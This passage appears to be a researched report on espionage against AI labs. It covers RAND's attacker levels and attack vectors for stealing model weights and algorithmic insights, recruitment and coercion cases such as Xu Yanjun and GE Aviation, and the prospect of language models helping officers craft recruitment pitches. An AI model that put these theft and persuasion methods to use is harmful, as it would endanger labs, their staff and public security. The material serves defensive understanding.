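# Human intelligence and close-access operations against technology firms and AI labs

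## What these operations are, and what an AI lab holds that they could take

Human intelligence means collecting secrets through people rather than by intercepting signals or hacking remotely. A close-access operation requires someone to be physically near the target's rooms, devices or networks, for instance to hide a microphone in an office or copy a laptop's data in a hotel room. Intelligence services have long used both against foreign governments and armies, and they also use them against companies that own technology a state wants. These companies now include frontier AI labs, which build the most capable AI systems.

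Remote hacking gets most of the attention. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cites Chinese intrusions at Microsoft, the US State Department and American telecommunications companies. A report on cyberattack from the US National Academies lists three requirements for any such intrusion: a vulnerability, access to that vulnerability, and a payload, which is the code that does the intruder's work. A hacker abroad has to gain access over a network, but can try repeatedly at little personal risk. Somebody inside the building already has access, and can read a screen, sit in on a meeting, or plug a device into a computer that an air gap (physical separation from outside networks) puts beyond a hacker's direct reach. The intelligence service, however, risks having that person arrested.

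### Officers, agents, access agents and insiders

An intelligence officer is a staff member of a state's intelligence service. The CIA's *Spy Glossary* defines a case officer's job as spotting, assessing, developing, recruiting and handling foreigners who have access to intelligence. This means finding someone with access, judging whether that person might help, building a relationship, making the request and managing what follows. Officers sometimes do close-access work themselves. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, cites press reports that in 2004 staff of the Australian Secret Intelligence Service went to Dili, the capital of East Timor, posing as an aid team renovating government buildings, and bugged the room where the cabinet met.

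An agent, or source, secretly supplies information or access to an intelligence service and is normally not on its staff. Ana Montes, an analyst in US defence intelligence who spied for Cuba out of political conviction, was an agent. Popular writing often calls intelligence officers "agents" too, which obscures who asks for the information or access and who supplies it.

An access agent gets close to someone else who holds the secrets. An example is someone who starts a romance with an AI researcher on behalf of an intelligence service. The agent may know nothing about AI. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that foreign services have used long-term relationships this way.

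An insider is anyone with legitimate access to an organisation, whether or not a state is involved. For example, a US court in 2024 sentenced a civilian shipyard contractor for stealing almost $600,000 worth of Navy computer equipment, some of which he resold. RAND's account of the case contains no evidence that a foreign intelligence service was involved.

These roles overlap. Montes was an insider as well as an agent. An employee who steals for himself becomes an agent once he starts following an intelligence service's instructions about what to obtain. But a researcher's spouse can be an agent without ever having had a badge.

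### What there is to take

The best-known asset is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) put the size of frontier models' weights in the terabytes and expected it to grow substantially. A lab can confine the weights to a small number of monitored machines and give few employees access, since most employees who use the model only need to send it queries. A thief who gets in still has to move a very large file out. With suitable computing hardware and knowledge of the model's architecture, the thief can then run the model without the developer's restrictions and without paying to train it. RAND's sources put training costs at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. RAND also counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time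 leaked irreversibly.

Algorithmic insights are the methods and design know-how that improve AI systems, including better ways to train a model, refine it after training, and run it cheaply and quickly. They are found in code, design documents, chat messages, slides and people's heads, and many staff need them to do their jobs. A tuning trick may take a few sentences to explain, while a bespoke training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Important insights can be brief too. Participants in RAND's workshop observed that an idea as consequential as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

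The value of a stolen insight depends more on who steals it than the value of stolen weights does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to make it more useful. A state that had stolen the method before its publication could have used it to improve every language model it trained from then on, if it had the chips, data and engineers to train any, but the method alone would not have given it a working model. The potential gain is large, since better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But insights also lose their value, some within weeks, as other researchers find the same thing or something better.

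Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that open a lab's systems. They are small and are stored on laptops, in cloud services and in code. RAND's 2024 work cites a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 changes saved to GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, contain unprotected credentials. Every employee holds some credentials, but few hold those that lead to the weights. A stolen password contains no technical information, and its value is the access it gives until somebody notices the theft and changes it.

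The last asset is knowledge of a lab's plans and its dealings with governments, such as when a model will be released, how many chips the company has ordered, and what it has told officials about a dangerous capability. The two RAND studies cover weights and insights but not this, although it is the most traditional target of the four. It can be conveyed in a sentence, and it can be found in mailboxes, calendars and meeting rooms, and in the memories of executives, lawyers and policy staff. The number of people who know it varies, from perhaps a handful for a negotiating position to possibly half the company for a launch date. The Dili bugs are a fair precedent, since they yielded the other side's deliberations, not technology, during talks over oil revenues worth billions of dollars.

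What a person on site can steal depends largely on its size. Someone photographing screens or listening at a door can get a password, a negotiating position or a training technique, but not terabytes of data. An employee can also memorize the technique, leaving no copied file for a security team to find.

### RAND's attacker levels and attack vectors

RAND's 2024 report sorts attackers into five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse these levels unchanged.

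| Level | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced security professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's own access |
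| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

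RAND's OC scale rates operations rather than countries. The most capable states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 for a handful of priorities. RAND's definitions include specialists in human intelligence and physical operations only from OC4 up; at lower levels, the outside attackers are information-security people. OC3 is an odd mixture of criminal hackers and disgruntled employees, whom RAND grouped together because it judged that defending against either costs about the same.

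RAND defines an attack vector as a single technique that brings an attacker closer to the asset. A real operation usually chains several together. The 2024 report lists 38 vectors for stealing weights, in nine categories, and the July 2026 study lists 44 in the same categories. Five categories are mainly digital: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access-control system, bypassing it, and attacking AI-specific software. A sixth covers the supply chain, and the remaining three cover the human and physical vectors.

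| Category | 2024 list, for weights | 2026 list, for insights |
|---|---|---|
| Human intelligence | Bribes and cooperation; extortion; candidate placement; organisational leverage; organisationally approved access | Bribes and cooperation; extortion; seduction; candidate placement; organisational leverage; former employees; elicitation |
| Unauthorised physical access | Direct access to systems; planted portable devices; access to devices elsewhere; evasion of physical access controls; penetration of hardware security; armed break-in; military takeover | The same seven, plus removal of devices and storage; shoulder surfing |
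| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Digital access to air-gapped networks; side-channel attacks; eavesdropping and wiretaps | The same three, plus external surveillance; internal surveillance; optical or acoustic reflections; surveillance through other devices; attacks on network components; attacks on other devices |

Candidate placement means training someone to get a job at the target. Organisational leverage means gaining a financial or legal hold over the company, for example through an investment that looked innocent. Elicitation means drawing information out of someone who does not know the conversation's purpose. Side-channel attacks read equipment's emanations, which are its unintended electromagnetic, acoustic or power signals. Not everything in the bottom row needs a person nearby, since a hacker abroad could take over a meeting-room camera. RAND also puts some methods that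 rely on deceiving people in other categories. It lists social engineering (tricking staff into helping an attacker) under credentials, and it lists front companies under the supply chain.

By this count, the three categories account for 15 of the 38 vectors for weights and 25 of the 44 for insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mark six vectors as new and specific to insights, and five of those are human or physical: former employees, elicitation, external surveillance, internal surveillance, and shoulder surfing. They describe the other 38 as inherited, although the two lists do not match exactly. Seduction has no entry of its own in the 2024 table, and password-guessing is missing from the later one. The human and physical share is larger for insights because a photograph of a whiteboard may be enough to steal a method but not weights.

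These vectors also explain much of the gap between the top two levels and the rest. In the feasibility scores RAND drew from its experts, nine vectors become feasible only at OC4 or OC5 (the report's text says eight, but its table shows nine). Seven of the nine are human, physical or based on emanations: candidate placement, organisational leverage, evasion of physical access controls, penetration of hardware security, armed break-in, military takeover and side-channel attacks. Most of them require things that money cannot buy quickly. A state placing a candidate can use people it began training before it chose the target. A team that enters a building needs somewhere to retreat to and a government that will back it if the police come. RAND's scores also account for an attacker's willingness to take such risks.

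Attackers weaker than great powers can use human methods too. RAND's experts thought bribery and extortion feasible at levels as low as OC3, and participants in the 2026 study thought even amateurs could exploit former employees. The top levels are distinguished by patience, trained staff and state protection. These judgements are also less certain than those about digital attacks. RAND's 2024 experts largely agreed about digital attacks but gave widely varying answers about human, physical and supply-chain ones, and they agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers. Participants in the workshop behind the 2026 study ranked human intelligence as the highest-priority threat, but only three of the 20 had expertise in human intelligence attacks.

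### The public record and its bias

Outsiders learn about these operations from courts, declassified histories, leaks and anonymous officials. Convictions are the strongest evidence because prosecutors had to prove who did what, whereas an indictment is only an accusation. But court records cover only people who were caught. Declassified histories also describe successful operations, but usually decades later, and the service chooses what to release. Leaks can reveal recent successes, but only those of the services whose information leaked. For example, the Washington Post used leaked documents to report in 2013 that US agencies had mounted 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. Anonymous officials can discuss current cases, but outsiders can't check what they say. RAND's lists rely partly on this kind of testimony. For a few advanced state techniques, RAND accepted the word of several experts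 that real cases existed, although there was no public evidence of them.

All of this material is more likely to cover failed operations than successful ones, because an undetected theft produces no defendant and no news story. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved Great Seal of the United States with one of its best listening devices hidden inside, and American intelligence did not find the device until 1952.

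The number of known cases is therefore a minimum, and those cases probably over-represent careless operators and clumsy methods. This doesn't justify assuming that other operations succeeded undetected, because a lab that has never found a spy may have missed a skilled one or may never have had one.

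## Recruiting an employee as a source

A recruited source is someone who knowingly agrees to give secrets or access to an outsider. The source may be wrong about who the outsider is, because recruiters sometimes lie about the country they serve, but he knows his employer would forbid what he is doing. This definition excludes an engineer who says too much over dinner, or one who believes he is giving an ordinary university lecture, although some recruitments begin with such lectures. Knowing sources are usually more valuable to an intelligence service because they can look for a particular file and explain what it means.

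In *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Burkett calls the case officer's tasks, from spotting to handling, the agent recruitment cycle. While assessing and developing a potential source, the officer learns the person's wants and vulnerabilities and explores whether they would respond to a first request. The recruitment itself is often called the pitch. Burkett adds a sixth and last step, in which the officer passes the source to a colleague or breaks off contact.

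### Xu Yanjun and the GE Aviation engineer

*United States v. Xu* (2024) contains an unusually full public record of one such approach. In that case the Sixth Circuit, a US appeals court, upheld the conviction of Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS). Xu joined the ministry in 2003 and rose to deputy division director in Jiangsu province, where his job was to obtain foreign aviation technology. Between 2013 and 2018, he and his colleagues invited experts from foreign aviation companies to give talks in China. He generally chose people with connections to China, paid for their travel, and paid them after the talk.

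Engineers from state-owned aviation companies and from Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics did the technical work, so Xu did not need to be an expert on jet engines. Before a visit, they met Xu to learn which technology he was after. They then met the visitor, and afterwards judged how valuable the information was and what to ask for next.

In March 2017, Chen Feng, who claimed to head the Nanjing university's international exchange office, wrote on LinkedIn to David Zheng, a GE Aviation engineer who specialised in composite fan blades. Chen offered to cover the costs of a visit and suggested a talk on composite materials in aircraft engines. Zheng agreed to speak in May, during a trip to see his family. He warned Chen that an agreement with GE barred him from discussing his work there or sharing company information, but he did not tell GE about the invitation. Before the trip,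 when he had not yet met an intelligence officer, he downloaded five export-controlled GE training files without permission and saved them on his own computer.

In China, Chen introduced Zheng to Xu, who was using the name "Qu Hui" and posing as a director of the provincial science and technology association. After the talk, Chen gave Zheng $3,500 for his travel and the presentation, and Zheng understood that the money came from Xu. The sum was small enough to pass for a speaker's fee and expenses. A few days later, Zheng flew home with a standing invitation to come back and speak again.

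The FBI then began investigating the trip. Agents interviewed Zheng in November 2017, and he agreed to cooperate. He later signed a non-prosecution agreement. At the FBI's direction, he told Chen and Xu that he would like to take part in another exchange. The events that followed are good evidence of what Xu wanted, but they can't show what Zheng would have done if the FBI had not contacted him.

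Xu's requests grew quickly. He asked Zheng for a file directory, in effect a list of every file on his computer, and warned him not to use his GE email account for sensitive material. Once Xu had the directory, he called and asked Zheng to download GE files and bring them to a meeting. Zheng said GE was sending him to Europe that spring, so he could not come to China. Xu agreed to travel to Europe instead. He asked Zheng to bring his work computer and a copy of the files on a portable drive, and mentioned that earlier files had contained "pretty good stuff".

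James Olson, a former CIA chief of counterintelligence, testified at the trial that the request for the computer marked a move into the "producing stage", when a source starts to deliver. The judges do not describe Xu telling Zheng that he worked for an intelligence service. Xu seems to have made his pitch through the requests themselves, each harder to explain as academic exchange than the one before. Xu's defence was that he had wanted only open-source information. The judges replied that he would not have needed an alias or a cover story for that.

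Belgian police arrested Xu and an MSS colleague in April 2018 at the FBI's request. Xu was carrying envelopes containing $7,000, blank memory cards, a card reader and an empty hard drive. Somebody remotely wiped one of the two men's four phones shortly after the arrest, but investigators found messages about Xu's intelligence work on the others. They also recovered hundreds of photographs, including pictures of Zheng's family and a handwritten page of detailed questions about GE's fan blades. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*, Xu was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to stand trial in the United States. Prosecutors also presented evidence about the copying of visitors' computers in hotel rooms.

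A jury convicted Xu on all four counts in November 2021, and the judge sentenced him to 20 years a year later. The two counts specific to GE were for attempted economic espionage and attempted theft. The judge estimated the loss Xu intended to cause at about $50 million, assuming that a Chinese engine would take 1% of GE's commercial engine business for one year. Probation officers had proposed between $65 million and $150 million, based on the cost of developing an engine. Neither estimate measures what GE actually lost. President Biden granted Xu clemency on 22 November 2024 as part of a prisoner exchange, about six and a half years after his arrest (Rumpf-Whitten and Heinrich, 2024, *US swaps prisoners with China, releasing 3 convicted spies*).

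### Two accounts of why people agree

The traditional explanation for why people spy is MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise (or coercion) and ego. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) traces the acronym to a memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. The CIA's wartime predecessor, the Office of Strategic Services, told its trainees in capital letters not to try to buy people. But Burkett writes that by the Cold War, money was the first motive an officer would think of.

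Burkett thinks MICE is no longer useful. In his view, it reduces a complicated decision to one weakness and encourages officers to look for ways to control a source instead of building loyalty. A source who spies from conviction may come to feel like hired help if the officer treats him as someone who needs money. Threats work even worse, because they produce resentful sources who do just enough to avoid punishment.

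His main example is Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 and offered secrets for $50,000. Ames planned a single sale to avoid bankruptcy. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's counterintelligence chief at the embassy, paid him and told him that his safety was the KGB's only concern. Cherkashin said the KGB could protect him only if it knew which of its own people might report him to the CIA. Money alone does not explain why Ames then wrote out a list of virtually every CIA source in the Soviet Union, though he eventually received an estimated $2.7 million.

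Burkett proposes replacing MICE with RASCLS, six principles of persuasion taken from the psychologist Robert Cialdini. The table compares each principle with the GE Aviation case, which neither Burkett nor the court analysed this way.

| Principle | What it means | Burkett's example | Parallel in the GE case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocation | People feel obliged to repay favours | Help with a visa or a minor problem | Travel costs and a fee |
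| Authority | People defer to rank and to powerful organisations | An officer who seems able to hire consultants | Xu's false title at a science association |
| Scarcity | A fleeting offer seems more valuable | Superiors who will end the relationship without proof of results | None obvious |
| Commitment and consistency | A small step makes a larger one feel natural | An internal telephone directory, before any real secret | A list of files, before the files |
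| Liking | People trust those who resemble or praise them | Shared hobbies, family life, flattery | Compliments on earlier files |
| Social proof | People copy what others seem to do | Stories about earlier sources | None obvious |

The comparison is suggestive, especially because the file list is close to a digital version of the telephone directory, though MICE describes what a person wants from spying and RASCLS describes how an officer moves him from one step to the next. Zheng's fee, for instance, counts as money under MICE and as reciprocation under RASCLS. Burkett supports his criticism of MICE better than his claim that RASCLS is more effective. For that claim, he relies on Cialdini's experiments, which tested ordinary requests, and on anecdotes about famous spies. He does not compare recruitments that used the principles with others that did not.

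### What the data on American spies show

The most useful figures on motive come from *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study from the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre, PERSEREC. It covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences, grouped by when they began.

| Share of each group | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
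|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Recruited | 49% | 36% | 41% |
| Recruits whom a foreign intelligence service recruited | 79% | 56% | 59% |
| Money as main motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties as main motive | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Disgruntlement as main motive | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Coercion as main motive | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Passed information to a recipient | 91% | 61% | 72% |
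| Received no payment | 35% | 60% | 68% |

By "divided loyalties" Herbig means putting another country or cause before the United States, so the category includes ideology as well as attachment to a homeland. Since 1990 it has become nearly as common a motive as money. Herbig's summary has a lower figure for money in this period, 28%, because there she counts every motive she identified, and most people in the group had several. By either measure, money is the most common motive but accounts for well under half of the total.

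The share of volunteers is more surprising, because so much of the literature is about recruitment. Friends and relatives also brought in about 40% of the recruits since 1990. That leaves 16 of 66 people, about a quarter, whom a foreign service recruited the way Xu tried to recruit Zheng. If AI companies resemble this population, a company that watches only for suspicious invitations would miss most of the employees who become spies.

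They may not resemble it closely. Even in the latest group, 78% of the cases were classic espionage, meaning that someone gave controlled national security information to a foreign government, and three-quarters of the people were civil servants. The authorities had also identified nearly all the others in the study, and volunteers may be easier to identify. About a quarter of each group's offenders, and more in the 1980s, began by contacting a foreign embassy, although the press has widely reported that the FBI watches embassies' entrances and tries to tap their telephones. An intelligence service that chooses its own target can avoid that first exposure. The study may therefore exaggerate how often spies volunteer.

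Herbig is also cautious about motive. Her coders had to infer it from published sources, and spies who have been caught tend to describe their own motives favorably. She finds some comfort in the falling share who spied for five years or more, from 37% in the first group to 18% in the last. Part of that fall could be due to missing cases, because somebody who began in 2010 and was still undetected in 2015 would not appear in her data.

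Spying also paid badly. No one who began after 1990 became a millionaire from it, and only 12 people in that group made between $10,000 and $100,000. Across the whole period, about half of those who received nothing were caught before they could hand anything over. Others had never asked for money. But a state that badly wanted a frontier lab's secrets could offer far more, so the usual payment shouldn't be treated as their price.

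### Cases with and without a state behind them

A service may need to spend little to recruit a source, as one case in Herbig's study shows. Tai Shen Kuo, a Taiwanese-born businessman in Louisiana, was an agent who collected information for a Chinese government contact and found other agents through friendship. One was James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer from his country club. Kuo was the only client Fondren's struggling consulting business ever had. Fondren wrote him 30 papers between 1997 and 2008 for $800 to $1,500 each. In 2001 Fondren went back to work for the US military and regained a Top Secret clearance, after which some of his papers included classified information.

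Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, was looking for a lucrative job after retirement. Kuo told him that he was setting up a defence consultancy in Taiwan and would need partners. He also took Bergersen to Las Vegas and paid for his gambling. Bergersen gave him Secret information about Taiwan's military communications systems and about five years of planned American arms sales to the island. Bergersen believed the information was going to Taiwan, but he knew he was breaking the law. A hidden FBI camera recorded him saying that he would go to jail if anyone found out, and Kuo putting folded banknotes in Bergersen's shirt pocket. Bergersen was therefore a recruited source of the Chinese state, even though Kuo had deceived him about the customer. The FBI discovered the group by chance, when it searched the home of another suspected spy and found Kuo's name in his address books.

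The case of William Bell, a radar engineer at Hughes Aircraft, is the closest Cold War parallel to the GE case, since he worked for a company and the technology was the target. A Polish intelligence officer befriended him as a neighbour and paid him for documents about American weapons. This was conventional state recruitment, and it went further than Xu's because Bell supplied the documents.

States also recruit employees to get information about a company's users. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports that in 2022 a jury found Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, guilty of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to unmask critics on the platform. Prosecutors accuse another former employee, Ali Alzabarah, of similar help, but he left the United States before they could charge him. Many employees of an internet company may need to see user information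 for their work, and an AI lab holds comparable records of what people ask its models.

Two other well-known thefts would have looked the same from inside the company, but the buyer was a business. Dejan Karabasevic, an engineer at the Austrian arm of the American company AMSC, sold source code for wind-turbine controls to Sinovel, a Chinese turbine maker that was AMSC's customer. Sinovel used an intelligence recruiter's methods for commercial ends, including the promise of a better job. A US jury convicted Sinovel of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors did not charge economic espionage, which would have required proving intent to benefit a foreign government or its instrument.

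Peter Williams, an executive at L3Harris Trenchant, which develops hacking tools for Western governments, pleaded guilty to selling several of its exploits to a Russian broker. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to break into a device. The broker's customers included the Russian government, so a state could have gained the same tools it would have obtained by recruiting him. But Williams was selling to a market he had found, and the public case against him does not depend on an intelligence officer having spotted or cultivated him.

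In a current case at an AI company, it is unclear whether the employee was recruited as a source. According to The Straits Times, prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in 2025, of planting a device in its San Francisco offices to record meetings. He was arrested on 9 October 2026 and is charged with intercepting oral communications, but not with spying, and he has not been convicted. Prosecutors also say that an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. This may have been only a job offer, and prosecutors left open whether he hoped to advance his own business, help a foreign government, or both. His lawyer disputes their claim that he planned to flee, citing a US naturalisation interview set for November.

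### What AI may change

AI researchers may respond to different arguments from those that worked on aerospace engineers. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer, observes that many potential sources in the field feel conflicted about their work. He writes mainly about what American intelligence should do and makes few claims about current operations. He suggests that some foreign researchers would respond to the familiar appeal to help the West win a race with China. Others would find that race trivial beside the danger AI might pose to humanity, and would want to hear that only the United States can develop AI carefully. A foreign service could adapt the same argument for a worried employee of an American lab. In Herbig's terms this would be a case of divided loyalties, which neither good pay nor a clean financial record would rule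 out.

Language models may improve the pitch. Mulligan imagines an officer giving a model a target's social media posts and the reports of earlier meetings. The model would suggest what to say, which topics to avoid and how to answer likely objections. He notes that AI models already rival humans at persuasion in some limited settings. But a recruit risks prison, while someone persuaded in an experiment risks very little. A model that writes good messages could therefore help an officer get a first meeting without making the target any more likely to become a lasting source.

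Spotting could also become easier if case officers learned more about AI or had help from engineers. Mulligan worries that officers don't recognise valuable information about AI when they hear it, because the jargon is unfamiliar and the subjects range from chip supply to model security. He recommends basic AI training for all of them. Xu solved a similar problem by bringing in aviation engineers, and any state with its own AI industry could bring in AI engineers.

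AI also helps people who want to cheat an intelligence service. Someone with an impressive title and no secrets could use a language model to invent a stream of plausible reports and an image generator to forge supporting documents. Mulligan expects this to make false sources more common and harder to expose. Invented accounts of strategy meetings or training methods would be a particular problem for a service interested in AI labs. Stolen model weights are harder to fake, because the buyer can test them by running them.

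Mulligan proposes that an AI system handle the first contact with people who walk into an embassy, to sort true volunteers from false ones. Most walk-ins are useless or dangerous, but some of the best sources in history arrived that way. He cites a system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers by their faces with 98% accuracy, but adds that it would certainly do worse outside the laboratory. Even a small error rate would be a problem, since genuine sources are rare among walk-ins and a service could easily turn one away.

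Meeting a source may become the hardest part of the work. Cameras, face recognition and cheap drones let a security service follow known officers continuously and search old footage for patterns. Mulligan concludes that officers will need better cover and that those with no visible link to a government will matter more. These tools would help the police more than a company, which can watch its own offices but not its employees on holiday. Zheng met Xu during a family visit to China, and GE did not know that Zheng had been invited to speak.

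## Coercing an employee

Coercion means getting someone's help by threatening harm to them, or to someone or something they care about, if they refuse. With persuasion, a person who turns down the fee or the flattery is no worse off than before. Xu's approach to the GE engineer was persuasion, because the court record describes no threat. Open legal compulsion also carries a penalty for refusal, but the state makes its demand through a court or regulator. It usually addresses the demand to the company, which can publish the order, contest it or leave the country. An employee who receives a private threat has few of these options. Officials often combine legal compulsion with coercion, for instance by threatening to jail an employee unless the company obeys a public order.

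### The Google executive in Moscow

In August 2021 Russia's communications regulator ordered Google and Apple to remove an app made by supporters of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The app told voters which candidates had the best chance against the ruling party. In early September David Meyer (2021) reported in *Google and Apple stand accused of interfering in Russian politics* that neither company had complied. Henry Meyer (2021) reported in *Apple and Google's removal of opposition voting app in Russia draws ire* that both removed the app on 17 September, as voting began.

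The following year the Washington Post, citing anonymous sources, reported that Russian agents had gone to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow the previous September. According to Business Insider's account of the Post story, they told her to have the app removed within 24 hours or go to prison. Google quickly moved her to a hotel under an assumed name, but the same agents appeared there, according to AppleInsider's *Russian agents threatened Apple and Google employees over protest vote apps*. iMore's *Apple pulled Navalny Smart Voting app after Russian FSB agent visit* adds that the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, also threatened a representative of Apple.

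The effect of the threats is hard to separate from that of other pressure on the companies. A Russian court had ruled the app "extremist", and *Google Stays Silent on Russia's Growing Internet Threats* (Bergen, 2021) says armed men reportedly spent several hours in Google's Moscow office that week to enforce the order. Still, the companies had gone weeks without complying with the regulator's order, and they gave in soon after officials began to threaten individuals.

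The agents used the executive to put pressure on people at Google who were out of their reach, so she did not need to hold any secrets. They also had no need for secrecy, since anyone in Russia could see whether the app had been removed. An intelligence service that wanted a company's technology would have a harder task, because its victim would have to hide the theft from the employer, and this executive evidently told Google about the threat almost at once.

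### Detention and recruitment at a border

Estonia has the fullest public record of people recruited under pressure, because it prosecutes Russia's agents and publicises the trials. *Russia's Espionage in Estonia* (2019), a study by the Tallinn think tank ICDS, counted 20 convictions since 2009. That number is a poor guide to where Russia recruits most. According to The Record's *Estonia sentences Russian professor to six years in prison for espionage*, the study, which Estonia's prosecutor general helped to write, credited the convictions to the skill of the country's security service rather than to any special Russian interest in Estonia.

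The security service, KAPO, describes the usual method in its *Annual Review 2025–2026* (2026). Officers of the FSB's Border Service ask travellers about the purpose of their trip, their relatives in Russia and the address where they will stay, which lets the FSB find them again quickly. If a traveller looks useful and agrees to cooperate, officers in civilian clothes arrange further meetings inside Russia, away from the border crossing. The FSB looks for smugglers and other people involved in crime, and for anyone who works for or has ties to Estonian law enforcement or strategically important institutions and companies.

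Smugglers are vulnerable to coercion because the FSB can imprison them. Re:Baltica's *How smuggler helped Russia to catch Estonian officer* (2017) examined five such men, all of them convicted. The head of KAPO's counterintelligence arm told its reporters that refusing was virtually impossible, since a smuggler who refused risked a Russian prison and could hope for FSB protection of his business if he agreed. The offer of protection is a bribe, so even these cases are not pure coercion.

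A recruiter can also invent the offence. Breached Company, summarising a Swedish study of convicted spies, mentions an Estonian officer whom Russia coerced with a fabricated rape allegation while he was visiting the country. The officer appears to be Deniss Metsavas, who pleaded guilty to spying for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. In February 2019, an Estonian court sentenced him to 15 and a half years in prison and his father to six.

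The case of Aleksei Vasilev is closer to the concerns of a technology company. His task was to hack into an internal network. Estonian officers arrested him at the Narva border crossing when he was 20, and a court convicted him. In a prison interview published in VSquare, he said he had been afraid to say no to the FSB because "they don't give you the freedom to choose" and a refusal might have made trouble for him or his family. A convicted man has an obvious reason to say this, and he does not describe a specific threat. But an officer may not need to threaten someone who already knows what the FSB can do.

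### Relatives and exit bans

A state may be able to pressure an employee who lives abroad through relatives or property still within its reach. The clearest example is KAPO's account of Stanislav Matlak, a Ukrainian living in Estonia. In 2017 the FSB detained him at a crossing point in occupied Ukraine on suspicion of smuggling, questioned him and released him. Six years later it contacted him again and brought up that conversation, unaware that he had moved to Estonia. He bought anonymous SIM cards for the FSB, which used them to open messaging accounts for other operations. KAPO says he was not paid and acted out of concern for relatives and property in Russia and occupied Ukraine, but also that he had no moral reservations about the work.

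Ukraine's security service, the SBU, lists similar methods in *How to deal with recruitment attempts*, including persecuting relatives in occupied areas and threatening to ban a person from entering Russia, which would cut them off from family there. Threatening relatives is an old method. A columnist at eesti.ca recalls hearing of an Estonian-Canadian whom the KGB approached in Canada and threatened with severe harm to the family he had left behind. Canadian officials acknowledged at the time that such cases were extremely rare.

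An exit ban keeps the employee in the country while his job and perhaps his family are elsewhere. The authorities need not lock him up or accuse him of anything in public, and the pressure on him grows each week. Dual nationals are especially exposed in China, which does not recognise dual nationality and can treat them solely as its own citizens. According to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' notes, Article 33 of China's 2023 Counterespionage Law allows the immigration authorities to impose restrictions in espionage matters. Chinese law leaves room for an officer to offer to lift an exit ban in return for an employer's files, but public cases have not established this as a practice.

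### What China's National Intelligence Law requires

Many warnings about Chinese employees rest on the National Intelligence Law of June 2017. Under Article 7, as translated in *PRC National Intelligence Law* (2017), any organisation or citizen "shall support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and must keep its secrets. Du and Yu (2020), in *China Laws Portal*, summarise Article 14 as allowing an intelligence department to require "necessary support, assistance or cooperation" from any relevant department, organisation or citizen.

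Commentators disagree about whether this obliges a Chinese engineer in California to spy. On the broad reading, the duty comes with citizenship, and neither provision exempts people who live abroad. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* says without qualification that citizens have a duty to cooperate with the intelligence and security agencies. A citizen asked to help would also have little hope of persuading a Chinese court that the help was not "necessary".

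The narrower reading is based on the same words. Neither provision mentions stealing from an employer or collecting intelligence in another country, and both cover only work done in accordance with the law. Chinese security laws also tend to state citizens' duties in sweeping terms. China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), for example, gives every citizen a duty to maintain the "security, honor and interests of the state", which is too vague to predict what anyone will do. The power was not new in 2017 either. CCAS's *China-National Intelligence Law*, from an Indian research centre, notes that the earlier Counterespionage Law and the Cybersecurity Law had already granted similar powers.

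The broad reading of the law is the safer assumption for organisations inside China, such as the Nanjing university whose staff helped Xu, because officials there can enforce whatever meaning they choose. In California an officer can cite the law but cannot enforce it, so he would still need a relative, a planned visit or a property to threaten. An employee with none of these is hard to coerce whatever his passport, and an American whose spouse has family in Shanghai may be easier to coerce. The law is therefore weak evidence about any particular person, and employers who treat it as proof of disloyalty put foreign-born staff under suspicion for no good reason.

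### Is coercion a major route into technology firms?

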